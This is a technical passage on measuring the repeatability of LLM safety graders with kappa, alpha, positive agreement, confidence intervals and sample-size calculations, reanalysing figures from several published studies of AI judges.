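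Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B, which is (a² + d²) / [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]. B is 0.89 for the random grader and 0.88 for the running example, so it has the same weakness. They judged coefficients partly by whether the values stayed close to raw agreement in lopsided tables, but a coefficient that always did so would be of little use as a correction to raw agreement.

Positive agreement separates the first three rows clearly and is easy to explain. It doesn't correct for chance, but a random grader's positive agreement equals its flag rate, so readers can compare the two themselves. For example, positive agreement of 50 percent is far above chance at a flag rate of 10 percent but no better than chance at a flag rate of 50 percent. Negative agreement is between 94 and 95 percent in all three rows, so it is nearly useless when flags are rare. When "safe" is the rare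 verdict, negative agreement becomes the useful measure and positive agreement is nearly useless.

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue for the two separate agreement figures from a clinician's point of view. They constructed two tables to mimic a published study in which rheumatologists looked for joint damage in pairs of X-rays from 46 patients. When the X-rays were in chronological order, the rheumatologists saw progression in 80 percent of patients. When they did not know the order, they saw it in 37 percent. Raw agreement was 82.6 percent both times, but kappa was 0.45 with the order known and 0.63 without it.

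With the order known, the separate figures for agreement were 89 percent on "progression" but only 56 percent on "no progression". Without it, they were 77 and 86 percent. A doctor who has just written "no progression" can read the 56 percent as the probability that a colleague would write the same, a probability that neither kappa nor raw agreement provides.

De Vet and colleagues still recommend a reliability measure, such as kappa, for judging whether a test suits a particular population, as in screening. Safety evaluation is a kind of screening, so kappa or alpha is appropriate for judging whether a grader suits a set of responses, while positive agreement is appropriate for deciding how seriously to take one of its flags.

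### A coefficient belongs to a grader and a set of items

Kappa depends on the items, so "this grader has a kappa of 0.81" is incomplete without a description of the items. Verbal labels make the problem worse. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a statistics textbook, reproduces the popular scale of Landis and Koch (1977), on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.81 or higher is "almost perfect". The grader with 5 percent errors would get both labels, on different sets of items, with the same error rate. Vach and Gerke add that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher.

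Other properties of the items matter besides the flag rate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu simulated a grader that checks each of 210 responses against ten yes/no criteria and gets 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong, the error rate measured for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each response had its own chance of meeting a criterion, and Zhu varied how widely these chances were spread around 50 percent. Zhu used the coefficient KR-20, which measures how consistently the ten criteria rank the responses.

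| Chance that a response meets a criterion | KR-20 with no errors | KR-20 with 4.72% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every response | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Graders with the same error rate could have coefficients anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. About half of the criteria were met in every row, so correcting for the overall rate of "yes" verdicts could not have removed the effect. When the responses hardly differed, even a grader that made no errors scored close to zero. A grader with 20 percent errors on the most varied set had nearly the same KR-20 (0.46) as one with 10 percent errors on the next most varied set (0.45).

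KR-20 does not measure repeatability, so these numbers don't apply to reruns. But kappa also depends on the items, because both coefficients compare the differences between responses with the total variation, and both shrink when the responses are alike. Zhu points to one study that rejected models as graders if their reliability was under 0.7, although a model's reliability depends partly on which samples it graded. Zhu recommends describing the spread of the items next to any such coefficient.

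Thompson and Walter concluded in 1988 that researchers should test reliability on a population similar to the one where they will use the measurement. Testing on such a population may produce too few flags to study. A team that adds unsafe responses until they make up half the set will learn more about how the grader handles them, but the kappa of 0.81 it obtains will not apply to an evaluation in which 2 percent of responses are unsafe.

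The team can have both if it keeps separate counts for the ordinary items and the added ones, weights each group by its share in the real evaluation, and calculates kappa from the weighted totals. In the example this gives 0.25 again. The added responses must resemble naturally occurring harmful responses. If they are more blatant, the grader will handle them more consistently and the weighted kappa will be too high.

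### What to report when flags are rare

De Vet and colleagues consider the complete two-by-two table the best information a study can give. Readers can use its four counts to calculate kappa, alpha, PABAK, AC1 and both kinds of specific agreement, so they don't depend on the team's choice of coefficient. With more than two runs, the number of items that received zero, one, two or more flags serves the same purpose.

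The team should also state the flag rate of each run, kappa or alpha, and positive agreement, or negative agreement if "safe" is the rarer verdict. Raw agreement can stay as long as it does not stand alone. There is little reason to include PABAK. A team that wants to include AC1 should put it next to kappa and say that a random grader with the same flag rate can also score high. Shankar and Bangdiwala observe that researchers often leave out such supporting figures, even though they take up very little space. For the running example, two or three sentences are enough:

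> The grader judged the same 200 responses twice. Both runs flagged 10 responses, each run flagged 10 more that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 170. The flag rate was 10 percent in both runs, raw agreement was 90 percent, alpha was 0.45 and positive agreement was 50 percent.

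## Published cases where the correction changed the conclusion, and where it did not

Correcting for chance changes the conclusion in some published studies of AI graders but not in others. This depends mostly on how common the rarer verdict is, as the formulas predict. But some papers leave out the counts that readers need to check this, and one attributes a gap to chance when it seems to have another cause as well.

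### Regulated advice: the ranking reverses

The correction changed the conclusion most clearly in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study by the National Research Council of Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers collected 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as lending, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them. Six graders answered six yes/no questions about each response: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details appropriately.

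Each grader gave six verdicts per item, one on the English response and one on each of its translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The table shows the results for the safety question on regulated advice. Raw agreement and alpha are published figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Grader | Raw agreement | Alpha | Implied flag rate | Implied positive agreement |
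|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 0% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75% | 0.29 | 0.9% | 30% |
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 0.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07% | 0.51 | 2% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 | 14% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 | 61% | 84% |

To recover the flag rates, we can run the formula for alpha backwards:

chance disagreement = observed disagreement / (1 − alpha).

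For Command-A this is 1.33 / 0.91 = 1.46 percent. Chance disagreement is also 2q(1 − q), so q is about 0.7 percent, or roughly 13 of 1,800 verdicts. (A flag rate of 99.3 percent would fit the equation equally well, but the researchers say that Haiku stood out by calling most of these responses unsafe.)

By raw agreement, Command-A looks much more consistent than Haiku. Its verdicts differed between two languages in 1.33 percent of comparisons, against 20 percent for Haiku. Alpha reverses the order because it compares these rates with the disagreement expected from a random grader with the same flag rate, which is 1.46 percent for Command-A and 48 percent for Haiku. Command-A's verdicts differed almost as often as chance predicts, while Haiku's differed less than half as often. If Command-A flags a response in one language, there is only about a one in ten chance that it flags the same response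 in another.

The study had no trusted labels, so it could not show whether Haiku was the more accurate grader. A common reason in Haiku's explanations was that a language model should not give such advice at all. The grading prompt lists advice in regulated areas among its examples of unsafe content, so this is arguably the literal reading of the prompt, and under it the other graders missed most of the unsafe responses. If nearly all the responses were in fact safe, Haiku flagged most of them wrongly. In either case, Command-A's few flags are little help in identifying the unsafe responses.

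The correction can also distinguish graders with nearly identical raw agreement. For the 56 requests about violence and crime, Command-A and Gemini had raw agreement on safety of 94.62 and 94.67 percent, but alphas of 0.37 and 0.80. These figures imply flag rates of about 4 and 16 percent. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write ten paraphrases of each response about regulated advice. On these, Command-A and Gemma had raw agreement of 98.37 and 98.17 percent, but alphas of 0.08 and 0.63. If Command-A flagged one paraphrase, it would flag another of the same response about 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Gemma.

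None of these figures comes from an identical rerun. The graders ran at their default temperatures, so the disagreements combine ordinary noise with the effects of translation or paraphrasing, and the study has no baseline for separating them. Some changes in verdict may be improvements. When a response predicted that a loan applicant's credit score was between 700 and 750, Gemini rated the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe because the response gave no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. Some paraphrases were meant to sound more enthusiastic or cautious, which could reasonably affect a verdict on safety or warnings. Alphas for identical reruns would probably be higher.

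Different graders agreed on the safety of regulated advice no more often than chance would predict. Pairs of graders gave the same verdict on 74 to 79 percent of responses, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. These figures imply six flag rates that average 13 percent, and random verdicts at that rate would agree 77 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from Haiku, which matched the other graders on only 45 percent of responses.

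### Refusals: one response decides the coefficient

The most extreme figures in the study came from asking whether a response refused the request. On regulated advice, Command-A and Gemma both had raw agreement of 99.89 percent and an alpha of 0.00. These figures are consistent with a single verdict that differed from the rest, so they do not show that either grader is unable to recognise a refusal.

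Suppose that a grader answered "yes, it refused" once in 1,800 verdicts. The response concerned has one "yes" and five "no" verdicts, so 5 of its 15 pairs disagree. The other 299 responses have no disagreements. Raw agreement is therefore

1 − (5/15) / 300 = 99.89 percent.

The disagreement total for alpha is 1 × 5 / 5 = 1, and

alpha = 1 − 1,799 × 1 / (1 × 1,799) = 0.

Both results match the published figures exactly. (They also confirm that the study's "percentage overlap" is pairwise agreement, because unanimity would have been 99.67 percent.)

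Gemini had almost the same raw agreement, 99.88 percent, but an alpha of 0.86. This would happen if it labelled one response a refusal in all six languages and another in only one, with a few items missing. That would give seven "yes" verdicts and an alpha of about 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. So the whole difference between 0.00 and 0.86 could come from one response that Gemini labelled consistently as a refusal. Both coefficients are correct, but 300 responses with only one or two refusals are a poor test of whether a grader can recognise refusals.

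On the paraphrased responses, Command-A's raw agreement on refusals fell to 99.47 percent, while its alpha rose to 0.66. These figures imply about two dozen "yes" verdicts. Because each response had ten paraphrases, those verdicts may concern only two or three original responses, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of verdicts on separate responses.

### Balanced labels: the correction adds little

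Refusals were much more common in the responses to violent and criminal requests. The rarer verdict made up roughly a third of the total, and the correction changed little. Raw agreement between languages ranged from 93.7 percent for Haiku to 99.35 percent for Llama, and alpha from 0.86 to 0.99. The six graders rank in the same order by both measures, except that two have the same alpha after rounding.

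Biskupski and Kleber (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. Their 534 items came from eight sets covering harmful behaviour, illegal activity, leaked personal information and other problems. One person labelled every item, and the sets contained similar numbers of positive and negative labels. Biskupski and Kleber selected 12 of 37 models and three of five grading prompts, mainly for their accuracy, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times at temperature 0.

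The lowest agreement over the five runs was 95.54 percent. Biskupski and Kleber also calculated Fleiss' kappa, concluded that agreement by chance was insignificant, and reported only the percentages because they are simpler to interpret. They do not print the kappas, but we can estimate the lowest one. If half of the verdicts are flags, chance agreement is 50 percent and

kappa = (0.9554 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.91.

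The next table applies the same calculation to other flag rates.

| Flag rate | Chance agreement | Kappa at 95.54% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.53 |
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.23 |

An approximate balance is enough, because chance agreement hardly changes between flag rates of 40 and 60 percent. Using kappa also would not have changed the ranking of the 36 combinations much. They all judged the same balanced items and mostly matched the labels, so their flag rates must have been similar, and graders with the same flag rate always rank the same by kappa as by raw agreement. Near a flag rate of one half, each extra percentage point of agreement adds about 0.02 to kappa.

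Biskupski and Kleber were therefore right that kappa added little to their own comparison. Their advice would be harmful in an evaluation with a flag rate of 3 percent, where the same 95.54 percent raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.23. Separately, they acknowledge that repeating identical inputs at temperature 0 may not reflect how much verdicts vary in real use.

### Two papers that discount kappa because one verdict dominates

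In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested how ten models respond to reworded harmful requests, with GPT-5.1 as the grader. The grader's safe/unsafe verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 90 of 100 responses. Golchin and Wetter did not report kappa because one verdict was much more common than the other, which they say "can inflate chance agreement and render kappa less informative".

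When one verdict dominates, chance agreement rises, which makes the 90 percent agreement less informative. If the experts had judged 88 of the 100 responses unsafe, a grader that always answered "unsafe" would agree with them 88 percent of the time. Golchin and Wetter do not say how many of the 100 responses were unsafe, so readers can calculate kappa only for assumed values. Assuming the grader and the experts gave the more common verdict equally often, kappa would be 0.69 if that verdict made up 80 percent of the total, 0.53 at 88 percent, and slightly below zero at 95 percent.

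On the paper's three benchmarks, the grader rated an average of 81 to 88 percent of responses as unsafe after the first rewording. If the 100 responses had a similar mix, kappa would be a respectable 0.5 to 0.7 or so. After the last rewording, the share was 92 to 98 percent, and if most of the sample came from those responses, kappa could be close to zero. The sample may also include responses to the original requests, which were mostly safe and would make the verdicts more balanced. Calculating the actual kappa would require the four counts behind the 90 percent agreement.

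Golchin and Wetter also compare the 90 percent with agreement between pairs of experts, which averaged 82 percent, and conclude that the grader did better than the humans did with each other. But the 90 percent measures agreement with a majority, which is usually easier to match than another individual. With three experts and two possible verdicts, 82 percent pairwise agreement means that all three agreed on 73 responses and split two to one on the other 27. An expert therefore matched the majority on average in

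73 + 27 × 2/3 = 91 percent

of cases, slightly more often than the grader did. This comparison favours the experts somewhat, since each expert's own verdict counts towards the majority. Still, the grader's lead over the experts on safety disappears once both face the same standard. For a second question, whether a harmful response would be usable in practice, the grader keeps its lead, with 94 percent against 89.

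*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports kappa but argues that a value near zero is not very informative when one verdict dominates. An attacking model rewrote each of 45 prompts until a small target model gave a response that broke the requirements. Three different graders judged whether the response failed, and a fourth model decided when they disagreed. The target was deliberately weak, so the graders rarely passed a response. Llama 3.3 70B passed one, and GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B each passed three.

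The three pairs of graders had raw agreement of 87, 87 and 80 percent, and kappas of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.11. These figures match the pilot study's 30 items, not the stated 45. With 45 items, raw agreement would be 91, 91 and 87 percent, and the kappas would be −0.03, −0.03 and −0.07. The three graders gave seven passes in total and disagreed on seven items, so no two of them passed the same response. The conclusion is therefore the same with either number of items.

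Khandelwal recommends treating the near-zero kappas as a sign that one verdict dominates, not as proof that the graders judge independently. This is reasonable with so few passes, since two graders that each passed 3 of 45 responses at random would have no passes in common 81 percent of the time. The data are too limited to show that the graders can't agree on a pass, but they also provide no evidence that the graders can.

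The way Khandelwal selected the items probably made the problem worse. The attack on each prompt continued until the graders, or the fourth model, confirmed a failure. The reliability figures use one set of verdicts per prompt, apparently from that final round. If all three graders passed a response in an earlier round, the calculation would leave out their agreement, and agreement on passes is what would raise kappa most here. Prompts that tested instruction-following took 2.4 rounds on average, so quite a few such verdicts may be missing.

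As an alternative to kappa, Khandelwal suggests reporting how often the graders disagreed in each category. They disagreed on none of the 15 reasoning items, 2 of the 15 tool-use items and 5 of the 15 instruction-following items. These counts help a team find the difficult items, but they still measure raw agreement, with no correction for chance. On the reasoning items, every grader answered "fail" every time, so a grader that always answered "fail" would have agreed with them perfectly.

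### Exact match of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues reported a large gap between raw and corrected agreement for all 21 of their graders. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two answers, the graders matched the human verdict 79 to 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, an average gap of 38.6 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They describe the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as about equally common, which makes chance agreement roughly one third, and say a match of 85 percent then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

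The arithmetic does not work. With chance agreement of one third,

kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

For the correction to lower agreement from 0.85 to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71 percent. That could happen only if the humans and the grader both gave one verdict more than four fifths of the time, but the verdicts are described as balanced.

Ties probably explain much of the gap. Norman and colleagues state that their exact-match figure excludes every comparison that humans called a tie. They do not say the same about kappa, which they seem to have calculated on all comparisons and all three verdicts. To see how much this could matter, suppose humans judge 1,000 comparisons, prefer each answer 400 times and call 200 ties. The grader never calls a tie. It picks the humans' winner in 85 percent of the 800 decided cases and chooses each answer equally often overall.

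| Comparisons included | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with a human winner | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| All 1,000 | 68% | 40% | 0.47 |

The gap between agreement in the first row and kappa in the second is 38 points, almost exactly the published average. When both are computed on the same comparisons, the gap is 15 points without ties and 21 points with them. The example shows that ordinary figures for ties would be enough to produce the published gap, but it does not prove that this is what happened, since the true share of ties may be different.

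Results on RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, support this explanation. It has two possible correct answers and no human ties, and Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so chance agreement should be about 50 percent. Kappa should then be twice the exact match minus 1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this predicts 2 × 0.937 − 1 = 0.874, and the published value is 0.873. The published kappas for all 21 graders are within about 0.04 of the predictions. On JudgeBench, which also has objectively correct answers, they are within 0.09.

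Haldar and Hockenmaier also used MT-Bench, but counted ties in both percent agreement and alpha. On 761 comparisons, GPT-4 and three open models matched the human majority 56 to 72 percent of the time, well below the figures that leave ties out. The models were older and the selection of comparisons was different, so ties may not account for the whole difference. The percentage and alpha are also not fully comparable, because the percentage is measured against the majority verdict, while alpha treats a tie as closer to either answer than the two answers are to each other.

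Mixing different sets of items can also distort a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth by exact match on MT-Bench but thirteenth by kappa. The lower rank may reflect a correction for lucky agreement, or the grader may simply have handled ties differently from its competitors. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend a chance-corrected figure, but the difference between it and raw agreement measures chance only if both use the same items and the same set of possible verdicts. A team that drops a yes/no safety grader's unreadable or "unsure" verdicts from raw agreement therefore has to drop them from kappa as well.

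### Alpha without raw agreement

Haldar and Hockenmaier reported alpha for the three graders that checked summaries against their sources, but not raw agreement or flag rates. They reran identical requests at a temperature of 0.6, though not as part of a safety evaluation. The middle columns below show how much the unreported raw agreement depends on the flag rate.

| Grader | Alpha | Raw agreement if 50% are flags | Raw agreement if 10% are flags | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority vote |
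|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 66% | 88% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 81% | 93% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 89% | 96% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of the grader's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a random grader would score 50 percent. Llama's low alpha and 59 percent accuracy both indicate that its verdicts depended only weakly on the summaries. If flags were rare, a team that looked only at raw agreement could have seen a figure as high as 88 percent and missed this weakness. The paper doesn't provide enough information to tell whether that would have happened.

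Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off random sampling made the graders less accurate, and describe a trade-off between repeatability and performance. The evidence for that is weak, because accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, and for each of the three graders the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs changed accuracy more, raising it by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

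### High test-retest reliability with position bias

Correcting for chance cannot detect a mistake that a grader repeats in every run. For example, Qwen 3 8B, the grader with strong position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. According to the appendix, that figure is Krippendorff's alpha, so it is already corrected for chance. The uncorrected figure, the share of runs that matched the majority verdict, was 0.995.

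The problem is more serious on JudgeBench, where the correct answers are known. The table compares Qwen with Claude Opus 4.6.

| JudgeBench result | Qwen 3 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between repeated runs | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Verdict changes when the answers swap places | 36.7% | 2.2% |
| Kappa with the correct answer | 0.289 | 0.875 |

Qwen was the slightly more repeatable grader, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on more than a third of the items, and it agreed poorly with the correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend checking for position bias whenever test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95. A grader that sees one response at a time can't have this position bias, but it can have other biases that persist across reruns, such as flagging every response that mentions a weapon.

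### When the correction matters

The table shows when the correction changed the conclusion, made no difference or could not help. The cut-offs for common and rare verdicts are approximate because the effect grows gradually as one verdict becomes rarer.

| Condition | What the correction does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rarer verdict makes up at least a fifth of the total | Lowers the figure but seldom changes the conclusion | 95.54% agreement on balanced items, kappa about 0.91 |
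| The rarer verdict makes up less than a tenth | Can reveal that high agreement is close to chance | Command-A on regulated advice: 98.67%, alpha 0.09 |
| Two graders have similar flag rates | Leaves their order the same | Refusals of violent and criminal requests |
| Two graders have very different flag rates | Can reverse their order | Command-A and Haiku on regulated advice |
| The rarer verdict occurs only a few times | Gives a value that depends on one or two items, so the counts are more informative | Refusals in regulated advice: alpha 0.00 or 0.86 |
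| Every verdict is the same | Gives no value | GPT-4o-mini on regulated advice |
| The flag rate is unknown | Is impossible for the reader to apply | 90% agreement with experts: kappa anywhere from about 0.7 to below zero |
| The two figures use different items or verdicts | Accounts for only part of the gap between them | MT-Bench with and without ties |
| The grader repeats its mistakes in every run | Leaves reliability high | Qwen 3 8B and position bias |

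## How many items and repeats are needed

In the Canadian study, a single response that Gemini consistently labelled a refusal may explain the whole difference between an alpha of 0.00 and one of 0.86. A coefficient is estimated from a sample of items, so another sample would have given another value. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors is a 95 percent confidence interval.

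### Precision depends on the number of flags

Bloch and Kraemer published a large-sample variance formula for two runs with yes/no verdicts in 1989. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) review it in *Beyond kappa*. For n items, a flag rate of q and a coefficient of κ,

variance = (1 − κ)/n × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2q(1 − q))].

The formula is for Scott's pi, but *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that Cohen's kappa has an equivalent variance in large samples if both runs flag at the same underlying rate. For the running example,

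variance = 0.556/200 × [0.556 × 0.111 + 0.691/0.18] = 0.0108,

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.10. The 95 percent interval is 0.24 to 0.65. In the other set of 200 responses, where half of the verdicts were flags, κ was 0.80. Its standard error is 0.04 and its interval is 0.72 to 0.88. Raw agreement is 90 percent in both sets, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so it gives no hint that one coefficient is much less certain than the other.

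The next table keeps κ at 0.44 and changes only the size of the set and the flag rate.

| Items | Flag rate | Flags per run | Standard error of κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 0.03 |

With 20 flags per run, 2,000 items give hardly more precision than 100, because neither run flags more than a few of the extra items. When flags are rare and κ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the standard error of κ is a little over 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of flags per run. An interval of plus or minus 0.10 therefore requires about 80 flags per run. That means about 830 items at a flag rate of 10 percent, and about 3,800 at 2 percent.

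Published sample sizes that assume balanced verdicts can be too small when few outputs are flagged. In an example in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, an expected kappa of 0.70 with a precision of 0.05 requires 784 items when half of the outcomes are positive. The formula gives the same number if 0.05 is the distance from the estimate to each end of the confidence interval, and it gives about 4,360 at a flag rate of 5 percent. A team that mainly wants to rule out poor reliability can instead plan for the lower end of the interval. *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (Donner and Rotondi, 2010) gives sample sizes for this approach with several raters.

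Banerjee and colleagues warn that the large-sample interval works well only in much larger samples than most agreement studies have. They describe an alternative by Donner and Eliasziw, which includes every value of κ whose expected counts are close enough to the observed counts by a chi-square test. For the running example the alternative gives 0.25 to 0.62, so the choice of interval matters little there. If each run had instead flagged only four of the 200 responses, with two flagged by both, raw agreement would be 98 percent and κ would be 0.49. The large-sample interval would then run from 0.06 to 0.92 and the alternative from 0.15 to 0.79, both too wide to be of much use in judging the grader.

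Vanbelle and colleagues found that several common software packages report a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. For 200 items, this standard error is 1/√200 = 0.07, whatever the flag rate. Using it in the running example would wrongly narrow the confidence interval to 0.31–0.58.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by drawing new samples from the team's data. It works for alpha, positive agreement or any other figure, with any number of runs.

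1. Put all the verdicts on an item in one row, so that 200 items make 200 rows.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the coefficient from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent are the ends of the interval.

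The team has to draw whole rows, because drawing single verdicts would separate the verdicts that different runs gave the same item. It should also count the draws that give no coefficient. If only two of the 200 items ever received a flag, about 13 percent of draws would include neither item, leaving the coefficient undefined.

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest the bootstrap when agreement is above about 0.90, where the usual formulas become unreliable, but it can't make up for missing evidence. If both runs flagged the same three items and nothing else, every bootstrap sample that included a flagged item would give a coefficient of exactly 1. The interval would then run from 1 to 1, showing no uncertainty despite there being only three flagged items.

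Items are often related, for example when a set contains several paraphrases of one response or several responses to one prompt. Banerjee and colleagues discuss the same problem with patients' eyes. A doctor who examines both eyes of 100 patients doesn't have 200 independent cases, and treating them as independent can make the interval too narrow. The team avoids this in step 2 by picking prompts at random and taking every item that belongs to each. In the extreme case of 20 prompts with ten items each, where all ten items for a prompt always receive the same pair of verdicts, the set contains only 20 independent cases. The standard error in the running example would then be 0.33 instead of 0.10.

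*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) gives an example of how wide these intervals are. The grader, GPT-5-mini, read reasoning in which Qwen3-32B suspected a test and decided whether Qwen3-32B thought the user was testing its capabilities, its safety behaviour, both or neither. Zhuang and Aranguri ran the grader three times on 54 pieces of reasoning and compared the majority verdict with a person's labels. On the yes/no question of whether Qwen3-32B thought the test was about capabilities, the two matched in 49 cases, or 90.7 percent. Kappa was 0.80, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.96.

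This comparison is between a grader and a person, but the same statistics apply to two runs. The figures imply that roughly 37 percent of the verdicts were "yes". At that rate, the large-sample formula gives nearly the same interval, 0.64 to 0.97. If only 10 percent had been "yes", the same raw agreement on 54 items would have given a kappa of 0.49 and an interval of 0.10 to 0.87.

No interval accounts for the choice of which items to count. Zhuang and Aranguri excluded five cases in which the person judged that the model had not really suspected a test. With those five included, kappa was 0.71, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.89.

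### An interval from a statistical model

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute propose another way to estimate the uncertainty in alpha. They fit a Bayesian model in which each score depends on the grader, the item and the system that wrote the answer, which gives a range of plausible values for the effect of each. They then draw one set of these values, simulate a complete set of scores from it and calculate alpha. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of alphas, whose spread is the uncertainty interval.

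The fitted model can also help explain a low alpha. In a simulated example where human and AI graders scored answers from 1 to 10, alpha was below zero. Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's estimated tendency to score high or low, simulated the scores again, and found a much higher alpha. The graders had disagreed mainly because some were consistently stricter than others. For reruns of one yes/no grader, the same approach would use a model for binary outcomes and estimate an effect for each run instead of each grader. A large run effect would suggest something like a model update. If the runs were interchangeable, there would be no run effect to subtract.

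The interval's reliability depends on the model used to compute it. The example model has a separate fixed effect for each of its four questions, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from choosing those four. A team that wants to generalise to new items has to treat its items as a random sample in the model, as the bootstrap does automatically.

### Adding flagged and borderline items

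Kappa's precision depends on the number of flagged items, so a team with few of them may want to add more. Doing so also changes kappa itself, because kappa depends on the mix of items. In an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, and splitting those agreements almost evenly between "yes" and "no" raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.77.

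Adding responses can raise or lower κ, depending on which ones the team adds, and the new value describes the enlarged set rather than the original. Suppose the grader in the running example flags each of 40 responses half the time and never flags the other 160, which is one of the patterns that fit its table. Adding 40 plainly harmful responses that it always flags would raise κ from 0.44 to 0.78. Adding 40 more responses that it flags half the time would instead lower κ to 0.40.

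To recover the original figure, the team has to record how it selected the items and weight them accordingly. The grader judges every response once anyway, so the team can use those verdicts to choose which responses to regrade. For example, if the grader flagged 200 of 2,000 responses, the team could regrade a random half of the flagged ones and a random tenth of the rest.

| First verdict | Responses | Regraded | Flagged in run 2 | Weight per regraded item |
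|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 200 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| No flag | 1,800 | 180 | 10 | 10 |

The weighted counts are 100, 100, 100 and 1,700, which give a raw agreement of 90 percent and a κ of 0.44. Without the weights, the same verdicts would give a raw agreement of 79 percent and a κ of 0.47. The standard error of κ is about 0.06, compared with about 0.09 for regrading 280 responses chosen at random. To compute a bootstrap interval, the team resamples separately within each row of the table and applies the weights to every resample.

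If the runs are interchangeable, regrading the flags alone is even more efficient. The share of flags that a second run repeats is q + κ(1 − q), so

κ = (repeat share − q) / (1 − q) = (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44.

Regrading all 200 flagged responses gives a standard error of about 0.04. A second run on all 2,000 responses would lower it only to 0.03 and require ten times as many gradings. Regrading only the flagged responses doesn't work if the grader has changed between runs, so the team should also regrade some unflagged ones. If the grader hasn't changed, the number of new flags in that sample, weighted to represent all unflagged responses, should roughly equal the number of flags dropped in the second run.

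Weighting can also make an estimate depend heavily on a few labels, so the common, easy items need a reasonable sample too. In another check, Zhuang and Aranguri selected 20 pieces of reasoning that their grader had labelled as real awareness of a test, 10 that it had labelled false alarms and 10 that it had labelled as no awareness. A person agreed with 18, 8 and 10 of these labels, respectively, and kappa was 0.80. Without any intervention on the model, about a third of its outputs showed awareness, and false alarms were rare. Weighting the "real awareness" group by one third and the "no awareness" group by two thirds raises kappa to about 0.92. But if the person had disagreed with one of the ten "no awareness" labels, the weighted kappa would have been 0.78, because each of those ten items represents a fifteenth of all outputs.

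### What repeats buy

More runs give a more precise estimate of how reliable a single run is. The five-run example, with 200 items and a κ of 0.44, took 1,000 calls to the grader and has a standard error of 0.064. Two runs on 500 items would also take 1,000 calls and give a standard error of 0.066, so the choice hardly affects precision here. Adding items covers more kinds of response, and adding runs shows which responses get mixed verdicts.

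The balance between items and repeats can be different for other measures. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many heart-rate recordings a study needs to estimate a raw agreement of 80 percent to within 5 points, if 35 percent of the recordings are abnormal. Three raters need 144 recordings, which takes 432 readings in total, while eight raters need 95 recordings, which takes 760.
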